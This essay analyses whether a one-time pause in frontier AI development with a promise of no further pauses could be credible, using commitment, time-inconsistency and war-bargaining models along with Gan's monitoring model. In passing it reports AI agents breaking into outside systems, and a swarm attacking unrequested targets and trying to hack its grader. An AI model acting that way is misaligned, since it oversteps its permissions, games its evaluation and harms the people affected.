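# Credible commitment in a one-time AI pause bargain

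## The bargain, its parties and the proposals closest to it

A one-time pause bargain trades one pause in frontier AI development for a promise that there will be no other. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given moment. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build these systems. A pause temporarily halts the training of systems more capable than the existing ones, which people can go on using and companies can go on selling. The restart is the resumption of development when the pause ends. From then on, whoever asked for the pause must keep the no-further-pause promise and not impose another.

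The side that asks for the pause gets time, which it can spend on safety research, setting up inspections or writing laws. In exchange, it gives up the right to ask for another pause. The side that accepts loses months of progress and perhaps some of its lead over rivals, but it gains certainty. This is valuable because a company can plan around one halt with a known end date, but not around an unknown number of halts that begin whenever officials become alarmed. The threat of repeated halts also makes it hard to finance a data center that takes years to pay for itself. A developer might well accept one long pause to remove the threat of several short ones.

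The timing of the exchange gives some reason to doubt the government's promise. Developers lose money from the first day of the pause, while the promise requires no sacrifice from the government until it wants a second pause, which may be when someone discovers that a new system is dangerous. The bargain works only if developers can believe such a promise. Everyone also has to believe that the developers will stop and that the pause will end.

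### A domestic version and an international one

In the domestic version, a government makes the promise to developers under its own law. The US government, for example, would tell OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop for a year and promise never to order them to stop again. It would offer the promise to get their consent. To order a halt without one, it would probably need a new statute, would have to defend that statute in court against very rich companies, and would depend on those same companies to learn what they were training. Only the developers pause, and they may find the promise hard to rely on because the government that makes it also makes the law.

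In the international version, the United States and China both pause, and each promises not to demand a second pause from the other or force one on it. Force could include cutting off chip supplies, sanctions or sabotage. Both countries make the same two commitments, and each can respond to a breach in kind. If Chinese laboratories restart early, for example, American ones can too. No court has authority over the two governments. Neither government has promised its own companies anything, so China could halt its own laboratories a week after the restart without breaking its promise to the United States.

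The two versions can conflict. Suppose the US government has made both promises, and two years after the restart it and the Chinese government agree that the world needs another pause. The two governments can quickly release each other from the international promise, but the US government would still be bound by its domestic promise to American developers.

Both versions also leave open what counts as a pause. A government can greatly slow development without halting it, for instance by requiring nine months of tests before each large training run. Developers would want the no-further-pause promise to cover such a rule, but the government would not, since it would then come close to promising not to regulate at all. The definition matters because much of what AI leaders proposed in 2026 was a slowdown rather than a halt.

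### Borrowed ideas

Most of the concepts used to judge such a deal come from economists who study contracts and government promises.

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes. A landlord who says the rent will stay the same next year can make that promise credible by signing a two-year lease at a fixed rent, because raising the rent would then mean losing in court. The landlord's sincerity does not affect whether the promise is credible.

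Sincerity does not prevent time inconsistency either. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan at the time it is announced, but its maker will later prefer to drop it. For example, a host sincerely tells eight guests that dinner will start at seven, even if some are late. The announcement is useful because it gets people to hurry. But at seven, with three guests missing, the host would rather wait. Nothing unexpected has happened, and guests who know the host had already predicted this.

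Other problems come from what the parties leave out. An incomplete contract does not say what happens in some circumstances that matter. For example, a homeowner might tell a neighbor who is looking after the house how to care for the plants and the cat, but not what to do if a pipe bursts. The gap is worse with AI because, unlike burst pipes, the dangers that matter most may be ones nobody has seen yet.

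Even a written term is of little use if nobody can prove a breach. A fact is verifiable when a party can prove it to a court, an inspector or some other outsider. A tenant and a landlord may both know that a scratch on the kitchen floor is ten years old, but without a photograph the tenant cannot prove it to a judge, and the landlord keeps the deposit. Similarly, engineers at an AI company know whether last night's training run broke the pause, but an inspector may not.

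Renegotiation means replacing a deal because both parties have come to prefer a different one. For example, suppose a father takes away his daughter's phone for a month because she stayed out too late. Within a week, she is miserable and he cannot reach her after football practice, so they agree to end the ban early. Both are better off, except that she now has reason to doubt that his next ban will last as long as he says. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties will never jointly want to replace it once it is under way, which was not true of the phone ban.

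Hold-up, the ugliest of these, means demanding better terms from a partner who has already given up something they cannot get back. For example, a builder might take the roof off a house and then raise the price by a third, when the owner can no longer easily hire somebody else. In a pause bargain, the developers are in the owner's position. Once they have paused for a year, they cannot get that year back, and a government could add new conditions before it allows them to restart.

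### What people asked for in 2026

Pressure for a slowdown grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems. On July 28, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 of them signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The difficulty, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone."

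The staff were asking for a capability to hold in reserve, one that would remain available after its first use. If the government promised no further pauses, it would have to refrain from using that capability again, however well it had worked.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve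 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, agreement is sought with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

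Amodei ranked possible international terms by difficulty, according to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that can improve themselves would be harder still. His model was the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

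None of this is a pause in the bargain's sense. Amodei wrote in the September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." A missile cap holds year after year, which is nearly the opposite of a deal in which everybody stops once and nobody may ask for another stop.

One of his arguments is a reason to doubt a single-use pause, although he did not direct it at one. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models behave. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, he argued, and an extra year or two would be very valuable. If he is right, a government that had struck the one-time bargain in 2023 would have used its only pause when there was little to learn, and would have had none left in 2026.

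Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI models, all endorsed Amodei's essay the day it was published. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and that if they did not, the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. That is a fair test of commitment up to a point, since slowing down requires a sacrifice that endorsing an essay does not. But a company that slows alone loses ground to those that don't, which is why the laboratories had asked for coordination.

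The same logic applies between countries. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Without an international bargain, that lead therefore limits how long any bargain between Washington and the developers can last.

Trump refused within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*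 (2026). A president with these views would find it easy to promise no further pauses, but the promise would be worth little because developers need to worry about later presidents.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the following week, however, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

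What Trump did accept was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) The signers committed each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length:

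- monitoring of what the models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

None of the four limits speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. As Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for later restrictions. The companies thus took on new duties without a promise that these would be the last. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start."

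In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

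That parenthesis matters because a no-further-pause promise binds only the government. Anthropic could still stop voluntarily, but it would be stopping alone, and the government would already have given up its power to make the other companies stop.

Amodei also did not ask for a final settlement in return for regulation, and his proposals are nearly the opposite of what an industry seeking one would want. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and endorsed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the law.

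### Where the parts come from

The one-time pause bargain combines parts of existing proposals. The halt comes from people who want more than pacing, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has pushed for a forced pause. It also comes from two international plans, Plan A and the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Amodei's embedded evaluators provide a way to check that companies comply, and his search for terms with China is a starting point for the international version.

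The proposal most similar to the promise is federal preemption, because in both a government offers to leave a power unused. Under preemption, Congress would bar the states from regulating AI, in some proposals in exchange for a federal law. A conditional pause, which begins only if an agreed warning sign appears, avoids the need to choose the date in advance.

Trump rejects even a slowdown and Amodei rejects a pause, so neither is offering this bargain. Developers and investors would have the best reason to ask for it if they faced a pause they could not avoid and wanted to be sure it was the last, but in the autumn of 2026 the White House was not threatening them with one.

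## Why a promise of no further pauses tempts its maker to break it

The domestic bargain has five moves. The government and the developers sign, the developers pause, and then they restart. Later, news arrives about how dangerous the latest systems are. The government then either orders a second pause or keeps its promise.

To see whether developers should sign, it helps to start from the last move. Game theorists call this backward induction: work out what the last player will do when the time comes, assume that everyone else foresees it, and go back one move at a time. The last player here is the government. By the time it moves, the developers have already served their pause, and nothing the government does can cost it the benefits. So it asks only whether a second pause would be useful now. If the answer is yes, it orders one. Developers who expect this will not sign, and the government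 does not get even the first pause. (All this assumes that the first pause ends on time, which developers may also doubt.)

### Houses on the flood plain

The general argument comes from the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be best off if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, however, the best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. The government announces that it will not build any. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can work out that the government will protect a town once it exists, so they build the town, and the army's engineers build the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* has a version in which the government promises not to bail out flood victims. The public may not believe this either, because after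 a flood, helping the victims is desirable.

Jakarta may be a modern case. It floods more and more often, and its government has proposed a sea wall. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models the city with builders and residents who take flood risk into account, and finds that government protection limits migration inland even in the long run.

Kydland and Prescott found this problem even when they assumed a government that knows how its policies work, looks ahead and wants what society wants. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict between groups.

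Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the government will make its later choices in the same way. That sounds like a description of good government. The trouble is that people act early on the basis of what they expect the government to do later. In the two-period version, x₁ and x₂ are what people do in each period, π₂ is the government's policy in the second, and S is the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond. A small change in the later policy affects welfare through people's earlier behavior by this amount:

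(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The term's first factor measures how much the expected policy changes early behavior, and the bracket measures how much early behavior matters, both directly and through what people do next. A government that plans everything in advance includes this term, but one that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives leaves it out because x₁ has already happened. The two governments choose the same policy only if the term is zero.

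In the pause bargain, π₂ is the decision about a second pause and x₁ is the developers' consent to the first. The term is large, since developers consent mainly because they believe there will be no second pause. But by the time the government decides about a second pause, it already has their consent.

The flood plain example differs from the bargain in who gets hurt. The public pays for levees to protect people who build by the river, whereas developers who wrongly trust the government endure two pauses themselves. Kydland and Prescott's other short example, patents, is closer. An inventor spends years on a new product in return for a temporary monopoly. Once the product exists, society would gain if everyone could copy it, so a government that considered only the present would cancel the patent. Like the developers, the inventor does their part first and must wait for the government to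 do its part. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose canceling patents. One reason is that governments will want new inventions in later years too. A government that has promised never to ask for another pause has no such reason to keep its word.

### The bargain in numbers

The numbers below are invented. They illustrate the argument and estimate nothing.

The first pause costs the developers 10 and is worth 25 to the government. After the restart, there is a 0.7 probability that everything is calm, a 0.2 probability of a disputed danger, which some experts take seriously and others dismiss, and a 0.1 probability of a grave danger. A second pause costs the developers 30 in all three cases, more than the first, because it comes without warning and they have been borrowing and building in reliance on the promise. For the government, a second pause is worth 5 if everything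 is calm, 20 if the danger is disputed and 100 if it is grave.

If the developers refuse the deal, they have an even chance of losing 30 to a government-imposed pause, so their expected payoff is −15. They sign only if the deal leaves them better off than that.

Suppose first that the government loses nothing by breaking its promise. Even in calm times, it gains 5 from a second pause, because the developers bear the loss. So it orders one whatever the news. The developers expect a payoff of −10 − 30 = −40 and refuse the bargain.

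The government may face a breach penalty, which is everything it would lose by breaking its promise, whether in money, reputation or retaliation. In this example, none of the penalty goes to the developers. A penalty of 15 stops the government from breaking its promise when everything is calm, but not when there is a danger of either kind. The probability of a second pause falls to 0.3, so the developers expect −10 − (0.3 × 30) = −19 and still refuse. With a penalty of 25, the government breaks its promise only if the danger is grave. The developers then expect −10 − (0.1 × 30) = −13 and accept.

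| After the restart | Probability | Value of a second pause to the government | No penalty | Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.7 | 5 | Pause | No pause | No pause |
| Disputed danger | 0.2 | 20 | Pause | Pause | No pause |
| Grave danger | 0.1 | 100 | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Developers expect | | | −40 | −19 | −13 |

The developers accept if the probability of a second pause is below one in six, since their expected loss is then below 15. A disputed danger alone has a probability of 0.2, which is too high. The penalty must therefore deter the government from pausing over a disputed danger, so it must exceed 20.

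The developers sign even though they know there is a one-in-ten chance that the government will break its promise, so the promise does not have to be unbreakable. But they need some assurance that the government will not break it while experts still disagree about the danger.

The penalty can also help the government, because there is no deal without it. With a penalty of 25, the government expects 25 from the first pause plus 0.1 × (100 − 25) from the second, or 32.5 in total. So on the day of signing, a government that expects less than 32.5 without a deal wants to face the penalty. After the restart, it wants to be rid of the penalty, a reversal called time inconsistency. If a disputed danger then appears, the penalty is the only thing that keeps the government from gaining 20.

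A penalty can be too large. A penalty above 100 would prevent a second pause in every case, so the government would have to let development continue even through a grave danger. The developers would then lose only 10, but the government would expect only 25.

Unlike the government in Kydland and Prescott's theory, the one in this example ignores the developers' losses from a second pause. A government that counted those losses in full would order a second pause only if the danger were grave, because 30 is more than 5 or 20 but less than 100. The developers would then expect −13 and accept the bargain without any penalty. So part of the problem here is an ordinary conflict of interest, which such a government would not have. But the developers would have to trust every later government to count their losses in full and to be honest about how grave the danger was.

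### No next round

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with each other again. A grocer who sells a customer rotten peaches makes a little money today but loses the customer. More generally, the folk theorem shows that the value of future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating now if the players are patient enough and expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely. The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that every call for a coordinated pause relies on this theorem.

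In a one-time deal, the developers make their whole contribution at the start, so they have nothing left to withhold if the government orders a second pause despite its promise.

Suppose instead that the government expected to want another pause with the developers' consent, also worth 25 to it, and that the developers would refuse if it had broken its word. The prospect of losing that later pause would act as a breach penalty, large enough to deter a breach if the government valued the later pause at more than 20 today, or 80% of its full value. But the bargain requires the government to promise never to ask for another pause, which removes this reason to keep the promise.

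Adding one more round to the deal would not repair it. The promise attached to the last pause would be as weak as the promise in the one-time deal, so the developers would refuse that pause however well the government had behaved, and the government would lose nothing by cheating in the round before. The same reasoning works back from the last round to the first, whether there are two rounds or twenty. It fails only in an endless game, which, as Kydland and Prescott point out, has no last round to start from. Even then, the developers' threat to refuse further pauses has to be renegotiation-proof, or both sides will prefer to forget the breach and carry on.

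The penalty therefore has to come from outside the bargain. A government also deals with AI companies over taxes, power plants and military contracts, and other industries notice how it treats them, so breaking the promise would probably do it some harm. But it could say that it broke the promise to prevent a disaster, and many people would forgive that. It could make this excuse even if the danger were disputed, which is when the developers most need the penalty to work.

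Rival states seem better placed, because they will go on dealing with each other and can retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain when this is not enough. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. The prospect of future dealings does not help them, because the one who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate.

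*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* applies a similar argument to AI. The first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might gain a lead that nobody could ever close. The other side would then have no chance to punish cheating. One commenter replied that the country that rushed ahead might lose as well, because the AI might end up in control. If so, there is less to gain by cheating, and a pause could improve everyone's chances. The author answered that a pause would then favor whoever was most reckless about that risk. Both points have force, but "impossible" is too strong, because the argument applies only to governments that believe they would control what they had built.

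### How the first pause changes the second

In the example so far, a second pause is equally attractive to the government whether or not there has been a first. In reality, the first pause and the years after it would change how much power each side has. Fearon's theory of war is about how such changes affect promises.

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fight anyway, according to Fearon, is that they cannot trust each other to keep to the settlement. Suppose one of two countries is growing stronger. It could promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it has the strength. The other country may therefore attack while its odds are still good, even if it expects no invasion and fears only the peace terms it will have to accept later.

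Before the First World War, for example, the growth of Russian military power alarmed German and Austrian leaders. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to keep them from attacking. But a stronger Russia could easily have pushed harder there, and Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The two sides could have had this problem even if they understood each other perfectly.

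Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Each side can use force to secure a share of what they are dividing, but force destroys part of it. The bargaining surplus is what remains after each side gets as much as it could have secured by force. Bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows, from one period to the next, by more than this surplus. In the simplest case, between two very patient countries, the declining one fights if

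Δ(1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction that a war would destroy and Δ is the increase in the other country's chance of winning. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Slow changes are less dangerous because the stronger side can make up for them with concessions along the way.

Powell's argument applies wherever people cannot commit themselves to a future division, even if no armies are involved. One reason Powell lists for why they cannot is "the inability of one Congress to bind another." The argument can therefore apply to Washington and the AI companies, although it is not obvious which of them a pause bargain would strengthen.

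Developers may gain bargaining power as AI improves. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause will become harder because more money will be at stake and the industry will lobby harder. Secret research will also be harder to catch if one person in a garage with the latest model can do what once took a team of PhDs. Dickens admits that job losses could instead make a pause easier, by making the public angry enough to demand one.

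If developers became strong enough, they would not need to trust the government. In the example, a government that faces no penalty orders a second pause whatever the news. If the developers could fight that order in court or in Congress without losing anything by doing so, they would accept the bargain as long as the order succeeded less than one time in six. But they could also defeat a pause ordered in response to a grave danger. A government that foresaw this would have a reason to use its power while it still had it. It might impose a pause now instead of bargaining for one, or refuse to let the first pause end.

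The government could also grow stronger. To run a pause, it needs inspectors, a list of large data centers, a legal definition of a forbidden training run and officials who know how to enforce it. Most of this would still exist after the restart, making a second pause easier to carry out. Suppose this raises the value of a second pause to the government by 6, from 5, 20 and 100 to 11, 26 and 106. A penalty of 25 no longer deters the government if the danger is disputed, so the developers are back at −19 and refuse. The penalty now has to exceed 26. Lawyers would set it too low if they based it on how hard a pause was to carry out before the first one.

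Developers who let the inspectors in would thus make a concession that also strengthens the other side. Finland refused to make such a concession in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides would have preferred to avoid it.

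Powell adds a qualification based on Fearon's later work. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides in the model never fight, and one side gives way little by little. They fight when a single concession shifts power abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Access to the data centers may be such a concession, because it could take a government from knowing very little about training runs to knowing nearly everything.

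A country that is growing stronger can sometimes reassure its neighbor by giving up part of its new strength. Similarly, a government could withdraw its inspectors when AI development restarts. This would make its promise of no further pauses easier to believe, but it has a serious drawback, because the government would stop watching developers just as they resumed building more powerful systems. Amodei's embedded evaluators would keep much of the inspection system in place.

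The promise between rival states would be hardest to keep if one pulled ahead after the restart. The state falling behind would have the most to gain by breaking it, and would have to act before the gap became too wide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. The same fear of falling behind could lead a state to force a second pause on its rival, for instance by sabotage, despite having promised not to.

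### Is there only one pause to spend?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a first pause would make a second more likely. Some think society will tolerate only so much pausing and should save it for when it matters most.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours for saving a pause until AI is powerful and improving fastest, when it would be worth the most. Having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously once AI has automated AI research. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might mean "disproportionately giving up the opportunity to do pauses at that later stage," he said. One reason is that the companies most worried about the risks would be the ones to stop, and the others would gain on them, leaving the worried companies with less of a lead to use up later.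 Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

Another reason to wait is that an early pause might seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The researcher Tom Davidson, who has written of having "limited chips to spend on pausing", has the same worry. Like Amodei, he sees little value in a pause in 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4. But he accepts that a pause today might make a later one more likely.

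Opponents of saving the pause for later ask why there should be only one. A first pause would create the machinery for another and show skeptics that a pause is possible. Dickens' argument also counts against saving it. If pausing gets harder every year, a government that waits for the perfect moment may no longer be able to pause at all.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several different resources as one. A company uses up its lead when it pauses and its rivals don't. Inspectors and laws can be used again. Public patience could grow or shrink, depending on what people think the first pause achieved. The COVID-19 pandemic left governments better at developing vaccines quickly, but it seems to have left many people less willing to accept another lockdown. Nobody has yet paused frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger.

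How large the penalty must be depends on whether a first pause makes a second easier or harder. Suppose the public is so tired of pauses that the government would lose 10 in support by ordering a second one. The second pause is then worth −5, 10 and 90 to the government, and a penalty just above 10 is enough to satisfy the developers. If a first pause uses up public support for a second, the promise is easier to believe, but the government also gives up less by making it. If a first pause makes a second easier, the developers need a larger penalty and the government gives up more. Those who want to pause early because it would make later pauses easier therefore have the most to lose from the promise. If it held, the government would have the inspectors and the precedent but could not use them for a second pause.

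## How long a pause can last before secret development pays

A promise of no second pause matters only if both sides keep the first one. Either state might break the first pause, because it could secretly train a better model while its rival waits. The rival would then have to detect the cheating and restart its own development before it falls too far behind. The response window is the time it has to do both, counted from the day the other state secretly resumes.

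In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled how this window changes during a pause. It shrinks even if both countries comply perfectly, until an agreement that worked at the start no longer does. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. That figure is less precise than it looks because most of its inputs are guesses, but the reason the window shrinks is better supported.

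### Why the window shrinks

Gan's pause begins at the Automated Coder milestone, when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers. At full speed, the leading country would then need 18 months to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The follower country is six months behind.

During the pause, both countries stop trying to make their models more capable but keep building data centers. Their compute, meaning the chips and electricity they can use, doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so the pace at which a country could resume research doubles every year.

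The follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, which means learning from the leader by copying its methods, training on its models' answers or stealing its secrets. If F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, the follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ(F − F_B)

where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in the example. There is a lot to copy when the gap is wide and very little when it is narrow. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap starts at G, the follower catches up after this many months:

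ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

When diffusion starts out about four times as large as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. (The full model also lets research speed up over time.)

Suppose both countries comply for a year. The gap between their best models is the same as on the first day, but the follower has four times as much compute. If it starts cheating then, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up. After two years of compliance, it has sixteen times as much compute and needs 5.74 months. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this growing danger.

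The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. In the main example the leader restarts instantly, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the risk of catastrophe, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of developing it. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused than if both raced.

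With inspections, the other side may discover the cheating and restart, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1. Let w be the response window in months and m the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret program. They detect it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country complies if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw))

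which is true when mw is at least 0.383. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

They also have to be willing to pay for it. Each country gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, and in the example monitoring costs it 27 times m. It will therefore accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Write C for the payoff when both pause, R when both race and B for a successful secret advance, and let k be the cost of monitoring. If the two countries have the same payoffs and costs, an agreement can hold only when

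ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / k

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. The two are equal when the window is 6.89 months long, a length Gan calls the critical window. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but after paying for them each country would be left with about 0.7, less than the 1 it can get by racing.

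On the first day, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32% chance of detecting a secret program in time, so a country that cheated would probably get away with it. It complies because it would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. A government that thought the other country's successful breakout might end its independence would surely want better odds, but even the most monitoring the two countries would pay for on the first day has just under a 50% chance of detecting cheating in time.

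Nor does good monitoring guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race, however many inspectors they have hired.

### What changes the date

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
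| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Going from the Automated Coder to the final milestone takes 36 months | 19.1 |

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this research cuts the probability of catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut in the game raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

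If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds as long as the follower would need at least 3.45 months to catch up. This condition is met through month 31.8, after which a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the planned restart in month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the follower would have to need almost 14 months, but it can catch up in 12 from the start, so the agreement never holds.

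Countries that are more alike have a harder time agreeing to a long pause. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it from secret development takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

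Two countries that are also equally capable have no gap to close, so any secret progress puts the country that cheats ahead. How long a pause can last then depends on how big a lead is needed to settle the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start at the original cost of monitoring. If twelve months of progress is needed, an agreement can last 12.4 months.

### Which numbers are guesses

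The window shrinks because of how the model is structured. As long as the follower's research capacity grows and the capability gap stays fixed, catching up takes less and less time. The month the agreement fails depends on inputs with much less support. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also only an illustration.

The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It had spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and called them tentative. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature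 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft agreement, estimated that an American pause might gain only around six months. If they are right, the window is already shorter than the critical 6.89 months on the first day, and with Gan's other numbers the agreement never starts.

The level of risk matters even more. In Gan's game, the probability of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. In the simulation that supplies the catch-up times, it is 2.3% after a three-year pause and 80% in a race. If the game uses the simulation's figures, the leader would rather fall behind than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can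 then hold until month 10.4. But it is hard to see how the agreement would last until the threat becomes credible.

When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the countries have so little to gain from pausing that the agreement holds only through month 0.1. The 18.9-month figure therefore depends on both governments seeing AI as dangerous enough to pause but not so dangerous that they would refuse to race.

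Gan also assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If the prize goes to whoever gets there first, the follower has little reason to cheat. On the other hand, Gan assumes that the follower's own response window, the time it has if the leader cheats, stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If growing compute shortens that window too, the agreement may fail in month 12.4.

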